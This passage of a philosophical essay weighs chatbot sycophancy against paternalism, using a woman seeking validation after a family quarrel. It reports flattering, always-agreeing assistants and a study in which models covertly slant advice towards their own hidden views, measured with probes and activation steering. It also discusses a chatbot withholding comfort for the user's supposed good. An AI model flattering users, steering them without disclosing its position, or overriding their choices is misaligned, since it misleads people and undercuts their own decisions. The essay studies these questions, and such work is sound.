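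OpenAI could have learned more by offering protesters three replacements: GPT-4o with an instruction to disagree when warranted, a new model that was as warm as GPT-4o but willing to disagree, and a new model that was warm and always agreed. Protesters attached to GPT-4o itself would favour the first, those who mainly wanted warmth should be content with the second, and those who wanted agreement would favour the third.

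### Altman on what users really want

In a post during the August protests, Altman admitted that removing older models suddenly had been a mistake. According to Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*, he was more worried about users who feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)". The words in brackets leave the definition of well-being to the user, much as reflective interest does, and "unknowingly" suggests that these users wrongly forecast how the conversations will affect them.

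Altman also said that OpenAI would generally treat adults like adults. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT* quotes him as adding that this would sometimes include pushing back so that users get "what they really want". The phrase implies that each user has a single real preference, but a user whose values later change may really want validation now and really reject it in a year.

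Altman gave another example, reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), of a user who wants to use ChatGPT less and feels unable to. This user is close to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but a user who feels unable to stop also returns daily. It is uncertain how many such users there are. Dolan's *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots but did not establish that these bonds amount to true attachment or a distinct addiction.

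### Three different requests

At midnight the woman might say "comfort me", "tell me I was right" or "always take my side". The first is a request for sympathy, the second for a verdict on one quarrel, and the third for a policy. For each, we can ask whether she understands what she is requesting, would still want it at other times, and would want it if she had never used the product.

"Comfort me" does best. She knows she is upset, and she can tell that sympathy would help without predicting anything about her sister. A week later, she is unlikely to mind that the chatbot was kind. People also wanted comfort after quarrels long before chatbots existed, although heavy use might make her turn to a chatbot for it first.

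"Tell me I was right" is harder to ask for in an informed way. If the user knows that the chatbot will say so because she asked, its answer is no evidence about the quarrel and can only offer something like comfort. Claire seems to enjoy praise she doesn't trust in this way. If the answer makes the user more certain, she is treating it as evidence even though she asked for it. She could more reasonably ask for the best case for her side, knowing that it was only one side. Her added certainty may also outlast both her anger and her wish for a verdict.

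Her understanding also depends on whether she can recognise agreement. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, and most could not tell the two apart. Many who did notice a difference thought the wording of their own questions had caused it. Yet in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, people who rated chatbots directly on agreement gave the sycophantic ones much higher scores. People may be able to see sycophancy when asked to look for it but miss it while working on a problem of their own.

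The woman who tells a chatbot to "always take my side" can't know what she is agreeing to, because the request covers quarrels that haven't happened yet. Naveed and Fain wrote instructions for two kinds of sycophantic assistant. The softer one had to be warm and supportive and avoid blunt criticism. The harder one could never say that the user was wrong and had to back down whenever the user objected, even when the objection contradicted its own knowledge. The woman may expect the softer one and get the harder one. If she misremembers what her sister said, the chatbot will build on the error.

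This third request will also look stable because it stays in force until she cancels it. Its independence from the chatbot is doubtful, since a year of easy agreement could make disagreement feel like disloyalty. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's similar warning about GPT-4o, that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. But the people Altman described traced their wish to parents who had never praised them, long before they used the product. One could ask the woman to use a more candid chatbot for a month and then choose again. If she still wanted an unconditional ally, habit would be a weaker explanation.

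### Binding oneself in advance

Other users ask for less validation. Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 8% of the discussion they collected concerned prompts or standing instructions to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. One user told it to challenge faulty reasoning and was pleased with the result. Another changed the opening of an instruction from "You are" to "Be" and found that ChatGPT now sounded like a robot. Some users complained when ChatGPT was cold, but the researchers did not track individuals, so we can't tell whether any of them had asked for bluntness first. No study appears to have recorded how people who demanded criticism in advance reacted when they got it.

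Psychiatrists and ethicists have dealt with instructions of this kind for longer. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any later plea for release. A Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, applies this idea to mental illness. Someone who has suffered because treatment came too late instructs clinicians to treat her in the next episode even if she refuses. According to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, people have promoted such directives since the 1970s for severe illnesses that come in episodes.

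According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a patient can write and sign an ordinary psychiatric advance directive alone, but a self-binding directive also needs the signature of someone from the treatment team, and the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, as van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) note in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

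The hardest question is when the directive should take effect. Because the directive is meant to act early, the main concern in the bipolar literature is how to make sure that the patient has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* stresses that most such contracts are supposed to apply when the patient is probably still legally competent. The woman at midnight is closer to this disputed case than to a severe episode, because she is angry and tired but can still make decisions.

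### Monday's instruction and Friday's message

Suppose a user writes on Monday, while calm, that when she is upset with someone, the chatbot should tell her what she is missing and not take her side. On Friday night, after a quarrel, she tells it to forget that and say she was right.

The case for following the instruction she wrote on Monday is that she meant it for nights like this one. If an angry message can cancel the instruction, it will work only when she doesn't need it. She also expected to send such a message, so it isn't evidence that her judgement on Monday was wrong.

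But on Friday she knows what her sister said and how much it hurt, which she could only guess at on Monday. Like Schelling's boy, she may have overestimated what she could take. People ordinarily expect a later instruction to replace an earlier one. Nobody else signed Monday's instruction or checked that she was calm when she wrote it, and the chatbot can't examine her on Friday. Unlike Ulysses, she can get around her earlier instruction by opening a different app.

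Whether Monday's instruction still applies depends largely on what she wrote. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* explains that English law gives an advance directive the same standing as a competent adult's present decision if it is clearly established and applicable to the circumstances. If Monday's instruction had been about her job applications, it wouldn't apply to a family quarrel and the two messages wouldn't conflict. If she wrote "even if I ask you to stop", she meant to bind herself. Without words like those, the instruction reads more like a preference she remained free to change.

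Her history might help, but it can be ambiguous. Suppose she has cancelled the instruction during ten earlier quarrels, the chatbot took her side each time, and she restored the instruction the next day after eight of them. Those eight cancellations may have been lapses, or she may want criticism on ordinary days and comfort on bad nights. The chatbot would do better to ask her the next day whether it should have kept to the instruction.

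Suppose she says yes after six of the ten. Let holding firm be worth 3 points to her when she later endorses it and −5 when she doesn't, with giving way worth 0. If the chatbot goes by the eight restored instructions, holding firm looks worth

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = +1.4.

If it goes by her six answers, holding firm is worth

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2,

and it should give way. The points are invented, but they show that a plausible misreading of her behaviour can reverse the decision.

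The chatbot could also avoid part of the conflict, because Monday's instruction forbids it to take her side but not to comfort her. It could sympathise, remind her once of what she wrote and ask whether she wants to set it aside tonight. Schrage's agent would handle an override similarly. If she says yes, the chatbot has good reason to treat her answer as a revision, unless Monday's instruction contained binding words. In that case, it has a reason to hold back the verdict until morning while helping her with anything else.

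The argument from consent works only if the user is one principal. Holding firm on Friday then respects her autonomy because she agreed to it on Monday. If she is a different principal on Friday, Monday's consent doesn't bind her, just as her sister's consent wouldn't. A defender of the instruction would then need a different argument, such as that it protects the principal she will be the following week.

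### What a setting records

Most users who want a different manner will probably choose from a menu before they write a careful instruction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* lists the base styles as Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. OpenAI added finer controls in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, users can set warmth and enthusiasm to More, Default or Less, and can adjust emoji and formatting. The choice carries over into new chats.

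None of these finer controls is labelled as changing how readily ChatGPT agrees. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that, according to OpenAI, the settings affect only tone and style. A user who turns down warmth hoping for more criticism may therefore get the same agreement in a cooler tone. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) tested written instructions about tone on two other models, and the results suggest that this can happen. Even under the best of several instructions, sycophancy remained at 89% for GPT-4o mini and 77% for a Llama model.

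Little public evidence exists about how people use the menus. The 8% that Noshin and colleagues found is a share of the discussion they collected by searching for words about flattery, so it doesn't measure how many users change their settings. The 54.6% of participants who chose a validating chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment were not setting a rule for later conversations.

A setting chosen calmly might express a user's settled view. But a user can also turn warmth to Less because she is irritated at being told that her question is beautiful. She may then forget the setting and leave it in place for months. A user who has left everything on Default may be content, or may never have opened the menu.

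What a choice means can also change over time, because More and Less are relative to a default that OpenAI keeps changing. Its *Model Release Notes* list five updates to the tone or style of ChatGPT's everyday models between January and May 2026. One in January made the default personality more conversational, and one in February made replies more measured. A user who chose Less in December was reacting to a default style that had changed by spring.

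Noshin and colleagues suggest that a chatbot ask new users about their preferences several times in the first weeks, because people often can't say what they want until they have tried it. The woman's choice of a blunt style would be better evidence of her reflective interest if she confirmed it after a night when the bluntness had hurt her.

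## The charge of paternalism and the replies to it

A user who sets her chatbot to be blunt has agreed to some criticism, but the woman who quarrelled with her sister asked at midnight for the opposite. If the chatbot is candid anyway because that would be better for her, she could fairly ask who gave it the right to decide what is better for her.

According to Gerald Dworkin's article *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X treats Y paternalistically if X does or omits something that interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, X acts without Y's consent, and X does so only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or promote Y's interests or values. A company that cuts flattery because it fears lawsuits doesn't have a paternalistic motive, though it may frustrate the woman just as much.

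Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), distinguished hard paternalism from soft. Hard paternalism protects competent adults even from choices they make freely and knowingly. Soft paternalism allows interference only when a choice is substantially involuntary, for instance because the person doesn't know a crucial fact, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. In John Stuart Mill's classic example, a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Mill added that if the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide.

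If the woman expects her sister to ring by Friday and the evidence suggests otherwise, telling her this is like warning the man about the bridge. Anger and exhaustion may make her request less voluntary, and the chatbot could check by asking whether she wants comfort or an opinion. But she may know the likely consequences and care more about self-respect than family peace, in which case only hard paternalism would justify overriding her.

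### The charge at full strength

Suppose a chatbot's developers admire independence and the ability to take criticism. They notice that many users want reassurance, and decide that this can't be what those users really want. They train the chatbot to withhold reassurance, and say that this serves users' reflective interest. But no user has reflected on the question. The developers have only assumed that users who did would agree with them.

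Isaiah Berlin warned against this move in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). Once rulers believe people have a hidden self with better wishes, they can ignore what people say and coerce them "in the name, and on behalf, of their 'real' selves". Berlin was thinking of governments. A chatbot can't imprison anyone, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can promote one idea of a good life to more people than most governments rule.

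The developers' claim is also hard to disprove. If the woman still wants validation after thinking about it for a month, they can say that she hasn't thought enough, or that flattery has already changed her. To take the charge seriously, they would have to say in advance which answers from users would prove them wrong.

OpenAI raises a related worry about its own power in *our approach to the model spec*. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, OpenAI says, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about the good of society, but the same worry applies to a company's view of what is good for one user.

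A developer who trains on users' ratings doesn't entirely escape the charge of paternalism, because this also applies a standard users didn't choose, namely that their verdict in the moment counts. Still, the woman asked for validation and never asked for her supposed later verdict to overrule that request. A developer who departs from her request therefore has more to justify than one who follows it.

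### If the later self is somebody else

One reply is that the interference protects someone other than the woman being stopped. If her self a week later is a separate party, stopping her at midnight from harming that self is no more paternalistic than stopping her from harming her sister. Donald Regan explored this idea in *Paternalism, Freedom, Identity, and Commitment* (1983). Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that we ought not to do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people, and that others ought to prevent us from doing it. He still saw reasons against intervening, since people learn from their own mistakes and outsiders find it harder to tell which choices are mistakes.

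The psychological connections Parfit describes between a person's earlier and later selves hardly weaken in a week, so the argument applies better to the boy who takes up smoking than to a chatbot protecting the woman from feeling regret next Saturday.

The argument would also justify a great deal of interference if it did apply over a week. Staying up to finish a novel burdens tomorrow's self, and so does lending money to an unreliable brother. A chatbot that treated each of these as harm to a third party could refuse to help, and the user's consent would make no difference, because she can't consent for somebody else. A hard paternalist who used this argument would no longer have to admit that he is overriding the person he claims to help.

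The midnight woman could use the same argument against candour. If she is a separate party, then on the invented figures used earlier, she loses 4 points of relief to spare a different woman a loss of 6. A defender of candour will answer that the midnight woman would be causing that loss, so stopping her isn't like taking from a bystander. But this answer works only if validation harms the later woman. Suppose instead that the sisters would make up anyway, and that candour now would only help the later woman handle the next quarrel better. The midnight woman would then be giving up relief for somebody else's improvement. The same reasoning implies that a medical student who gives up her evenings to study is doing unpaid work for a different person, the doctor she will become.

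Most of us don't think the student has that complaint, because we think she will be the doctor. Anyone who dismisses the complaint for this reason can't also defend interference by treating the later self as a stranger.

### Better off by whose judgement?

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein tried to help people make choices that leave them better off "as judged by themselves". They count a choice as a mistake if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They argue that a cafeteria has to display some food first, so it might as well display fruit, as long as customers can still choose cake. A chatbot also needs some default manner, so a developer could use their argument to defend a candid default that users can switch off.

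The phrase doesn't specify when people do the judging. In a later paper, "Better off, as judged by themselves" (2018), Sunstein wrote that the standard gives a clear answer when a nudge helps people satisfy a preference they already hold firmly, and that it can also guide nudges that help people with self-control. It doesn't give a single answer if people would be content with either outcome, or if the nudge shapes their later opinion. So it doesn't settle which reply a chatbot should give a woman who would thank it for whichever one she got.

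Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a deeper objection in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argued that behavioural economists picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The economist then tries to remove the shell's errors and recover the agent's true preferences. But psychology gives no reason to expect a consistent agent inside. Suppose a diner chooses whichever dessert is at the front. With all the information, attention and willpower he could need, he might still feel like cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. That wouldn't be an error of reasoning, so removing his errors wouldn't reveal which dessert he really prefers.

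The woman could be like the diner. Even with an accurate forecast and perfect self-control, she might want support when she is hurt and criticism when she isn't. The chatbot would then have no hidden ranking of these wishes to discover, and a developer who claimed to have found one would be supplying it. She could still be one principal whose wishes depend on her circumstances, as most people's do.

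The objection is weaker against modest corrections. If a user wants to keep her relationship with her sister and believes that silence will achieve this, the chatbot can correct that belief without knowing what a perfectly rational version of her would want. A standard that only requires correcting particular errors survives the objection, but it gives a developer much less scope than a claim to know what the user would want on reflection.

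Sugden's alternative, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is to judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not their preferences are consistent. He describes a responsible person who treats her past, present and future choices as her own. On this view, a chatbot should offer the woman both validation and candour and let her choose, and she is one principal even if she chooses differently next week. The hardest case for Sugden's approach is someone who knows that having an option will tempt her, and so may reasonably want fewer opportunities.

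### The idealised adviser

Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and situation and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so Railton concludes that clear liquids are in Lonnie's interest.

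Lonnie-Plus says what he wants for Lonnie, who is thirsty and sick, not what he would like to drink himself. The same distinction matters for the woman. Once calm, she may take blunt criticism easily and be glad of it. But if she fully understood how she felt at midnight, she might want her tired self to get sympathy and sleep, and to hear the criticism at breakfast. A developer who asks calm users what they like to hear would miss this.

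Connie Rosati questioned the adviser's authority in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). To compare the lives open to the woman, her adviser would have to know what each was like from the inside, including twenty years of estrangement and twenty years of putting up with an unkind sister. Rosati doubted that one person could hold all these perspectives, since some depend on not having had the experiences that come with others. Even if the adviser could, so much knowledge might change her until her reactions carried no special weight for the woman. She might find the quarrel trivial, for example, and the woman could reasonably object that it matters to her.

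Railton's theory also covers only what is good for Lonnie, not who may act on it. A waiter who suspects dehydration may recommend water, but whether he may refuse to bring the milk is a separate question. A chatbot has less evidence than the waiter, because it must guess the adviser's opinion from a few messages.

### Whether candour interferes at all

Dworkin's definition requires interference, and some kinds of candour don't obviously involve any. Suppose the woman asks for confirmation that she owes no apology, and the chatbot answers that it can't honestly say so after hearing one side. She can still refuse to apologise, ask her aunt, or open another app. She didn't get the statement she wanted, but she had no claim to anyone's sincere agreement. If the chatbot declines because it thinks the statement is false or unsupported, its reason isn't her welfare, so its refusal also fails Dworkin's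 condition about motive.

Unwanted criticism is closer to interference. Telling her once that her sister may have been hurt gives her information she can ignore. Repeating it after she has asked the chatbot to stop takes up her attention and makes the service unpleasant in order to change her mind. The objection is stronger if she asked only for help with her insomnia, since she didn't invite discussion of her conduct.

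Refusing comfort is the hardest refusal to defend. The chatbot can truthfully tell the user that her evening sounds horrible, so it can't cite honesty as a reason to hold back. If it withholds sympathy to make her stronger or to send her back to her friends, it is plainly acting for her own good. Seana Shiffrin argued in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) that refusing help can be paternalistic even when nobody has a right to it. Her example is someone who won't help a friend build shelves because he thinks the friend relies too much on other people. Shiffrin finds this insulting because he substitutes his judgement for the friend's on a matter that belongs to the friend. A chatbot that limits its sympathy to prevent dependence does the same to its user.

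In all of these cases, it matters whether the user can easily go elsewhere. A candid chatbot barely restricts its users if they can switch to a competitor that flatters them. But if every large developer made its chatbot equally candid, a user with no supportive friends would have nowhere else to get the comfort she wanted.

Covert steering is different in kind from open refusal, because it influences the user's own reasoning without giving her a chance to object. Suppose the chatbot has concluded that she should apologise. Instead of saying so, it lists four considerations in favour and one against, and presents the list as help with her thinking. She may leave believing that she decided for herself, whereas after an open refusal she would at least know that the chatbot disagreed.

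### Models that steer without saying so

*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often models do something like this. The researchers put 220 contested questions to six models, covering public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. One question was whether an adults-only wedding is acceptable. To establish each model's own position, the researchers made it choose a side six times.

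They then started fresh conversations of three kinds. In one, the model had to argue for a given side. In another, a user said that someone had asked her the question and that she leaned one way. In the last, the user faced the decision herself and again leaned one way. Two other models scored how far each reply backed one side or the other, on a scale from −4 to +4. The researchers then set the signs so that a positive score favoured the model's own side. From each pair of replies they calculated

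own influence = (a + b) / 2

ask influence = (a − b) / 2

where a is the score when the user leans towards the model's side and b is the score when she leans away from it. Suppose a model thinks the woman should apologise. If its advice scores +3 when she is inclined to apologise and +1 when she isn't, its own influence is 2 and her influence is 1. A model that simply agreed with her would score +4 and −4, which gives 0 and 4.

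When asked to argue a side, all six models did so at nearly full strength (an average ask influence of 3.87), with almost no sign of their own position. When a user wanted help thinking, she had less influence on every model's answer, and the model's own position had more. When the decision was hers, her influence dropped by another half point on average, while that of the model's position stayed about the same. Every model's own position had more than four times as much influence on moral dilemmas as on public policy.

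The models differed most clearly on policy. GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral and Qwen mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 leaned towards its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of replies, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%.

When someone else had asked the user the question, models one-sidedly criticised her position in 46% of replies if they privately disagreed with it and in 16% if they agreed. The table shows how often they criticised it overall, and how often they stated a view as their own in the critical replies.

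| Model | Replies criticising the user's position | Critical replies that disclosed a view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |
| All six | 31% | 15% |

"Covert" may be too strong a word for some of these replies. Grok gave a verdict in nearly every one of its replies but rarely presented it as its own opinion. A user who reads "you should report him" knows what Grok advises, even without the words "I think". Replies that reach no verdict but make one side look worse are better examples of covert steering. The study's scores also come from other models, with no human ratings to check them against. Each kind of conversation used only one English template and one reply.

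For the three models whose weights are public, Pradhan and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict which side a model favoured from its internal activations. On policy questions, the probe was right 88% of the time for Ministral, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies almost always followed the user. They then pushed the activations away from the side the model favoured. Qwen's average score in the helping conversations fell from +1.29 to −1.76, and Ministral's also changed sign, while Muse's barely moved. A random push of the same size had no comparable effect. When the models had been told to argue a side, the push had almost no effect.

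So in at least two of these models, an internal signal of disagreement helps produce the slanted advice, and the kind of request affects whether the model uses that signal. All six could set aside their own position when told to argue, which suggests that developers could train them to do so when advising too. Pradhan and colleagues don't recommend this as a general rule, because a model that always follows the user only strengthens the opinion she came with. They want models to disclose their position. Disclosure would answer part of the charge of paternalism, since the woman could then discount the advice. But Pradhan and colleagues cite evidence that warning users about sycophancy changes what they think of a model without reliably reducing its influence.

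The study shows how a paternalistic developer could operate without users noticing. It isn't evidence of paternalism by Dworkin's definition, because it doesn't show that any developer slants advice for users' own good.

### A mode for well-being, or an adviser who argues

An obvious way to avoid the charge is to get users' consent. Anderson and colleagues, whose position paper appeared in August 2026, want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose the chatbot's role: a concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks with them, and a coach challenges them. A coach that pushed back would briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or change modes. The provider would have to publish each mode's purpose.

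The woman who turned on the coach last month has consented to being challenged, so Dworkin's condition about consent may not be met. But this is so only if her consent still holds at midnight, which is a familiar problem with advance instructions. The proposal lets her switch the coach off at any time, so her wishes at midnight override her earlier ones. This keeps the coach from being paternalistic, but the coach may be off when she most needs it. Users who never turn it on get no benefit.

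Anderson and colleagues define well-being as a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, and suggest tracking it with follow-ups and standard questionnaires. Some of their outcomes, such as reduced regret, depend on what the user thinks, but others, such as better relationships, could improve even if she wished the chatbot had said nothing. They compare the assistant they want to a parent who won't give a child sweets on demand. That comparison is literally paternalistic, though they also mention mentors and therapists, whom adults choose for themselves. They concede that defaults, labels and menu design could still steer people, and want someone to audit these too.

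Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes an adviser that reasons with its user. It would model both the user as she is and the person she hopes to become, and give advice that narrows the gap. For example, it might remind a lapsed vegetarian of her goal when a host offers her meat. If she replies that she no longer minds eating meat, the adviser would have to work out whether it had misunderstood her, her values have changed, or she is making excuses.

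Lang's Anchoring Problem is that an adviser that sticks to a user's old values may hold her to a life she has outgrown, while one that accepts every revision will indulge her weak moments. If she says that she "never" held a value, the adviser's model of her was probably wrong, and if she says that she "no longer" holds it, she may have changed. Neither answer is reliable if she is fooling herself, so the adviser asks what she was feeling when it made the suggestion and why the value no longer seems right. It expects better reasons for a sudden, large change than for a small one, and it has to give reasons for its own doubts. Lang places this adviser between "paternalism and docility" because it can't stop her from doing anything but won't revise its model of her without an explanation.

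Suppose the woman has told such an adviser that she wants to be someone who admits her mistakes. At midnight she writes that she is sick of always being the one who apologises. A flattering chatbot would agree and a domineering one would tell her to apologise anyway, but Lang's adviser might ask whether she has really apologised more often than her sister, and whether she would have said the same on Sunday. If it learns that she has apologised after every quarrel for ten years, then her complaint would be the start of a better view of the relationship, and she should give up her old aim. Lang allows for this, citing Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong.

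The demand for reasons is the weak point. At midnight the woman may be too tired to defend a sound change of mind, and someone who argues well can make an excuse sound like a good reason. The adviser also judges whether her explanation is good enough. If it keeps advising her by values she has disowned, it comes close to acting like the developer that claims to know her real self, though she can at least see what it is doing and argue back.

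Both proposals count the user as one principal. Anderson and colleagues treat the conflict between now and later as a question of "when", and keep the question of "who" for conflicts between the user and other people. Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who thinks someone in this kind of conflict seems to be "two valuers at once". But he says his adviser should never have to choose between the present person and the one she hopes to become, because a proper account of her hopes would include how fast she wants to change and what she would give up to do it.

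### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

The two best-known public documents on how chatbots should behave are meant to rule out both flattery and paternalism. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The table compares the two documents' guidance.

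| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | No flattery or sycophancy, and no white lies | Don't tell people what they seem to want to hear |
| Autonomy | Help people on their own terms and respect decisions about their own lives | Raise what the user has overlooked, but leave the decision to her |
| Reliance | Acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
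| Long-term interest | Care about long-term well-being, and don't serve impulses at its expense | Consider how the user might respond to more information or more time to think |

The constitution gives well-being more independent weight. Under it, Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while helping her find other support. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

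The Spec puts more emphasis on the risk of a model that thinks it knows best. It warns against optimising for "immediate approval", but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. It allows the model to point out that a choice that feels harder now would better serve the user's deeper commitments. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has removed passages about kindness and loving humanity, and that the Spec still relies on rules where the constitution emphasises character.

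He criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having answers too obvious to help with hard cases. The example of the angry email also helps little with the quarrel, because the user decides whether to send the email. In the quarrel, the woman at midnight wants the chatbot itself to say that she was right, and respect for her decisions doesn't determine what it should assert.

Honesty settles more of the question. Under either document, the chatbot could comfort her but shouldn't tell her that she owes her sister nothing unless it has good reason to think so. According to the constitution, Claude can choose what to emphasise and say it compassionately, but shouldn't mislead people or be deliberately vague. Claude could still write the strongest case in her favour if she asked, because the constitution's honesty rules cover sincere assertions, not arguments a user has requested.

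The right response is less clear if she tells the chatbot to drop the subject of her sister. The constitution lets users turn off some protective habits, such as suggesting professional help (if there is no sign of risk). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Spec leaves most rules as defaults that users can change. Both documents therefore seem to allow a night of sympathy without criticism, but they might diverge after the fortieth such night. Claude should then consider whether she would endorse relying on it this way, while OpenAI's model should look for ways to help her handle quarrels herself. Neither document explains how a model should find out what she would endorse, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

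The research group Forethought takes a similar position to the Spec in *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a draft written for such documents. It wants the model to be "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker", and to often ask questions before it advises. It warns that a model that raises too many considerations may become annoying or push an agenda.

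Both companies' documents treat the user as one principal, most clearly when she has heard the warning and still says no. They give her informed refusal great weight in decisions about her own life. If the woman of next week were a separate principal, the woman at midnight couldn't give up the later woman's claim, and the chatbot would have to keep pressing it. What she might think later gives the chatbot a reason to speak up, but no authority to overrule her. She still can't require it to say sincerely that she was right, but that limit comes from the chatbot's honesty and would apply even if she had no later self to consider.
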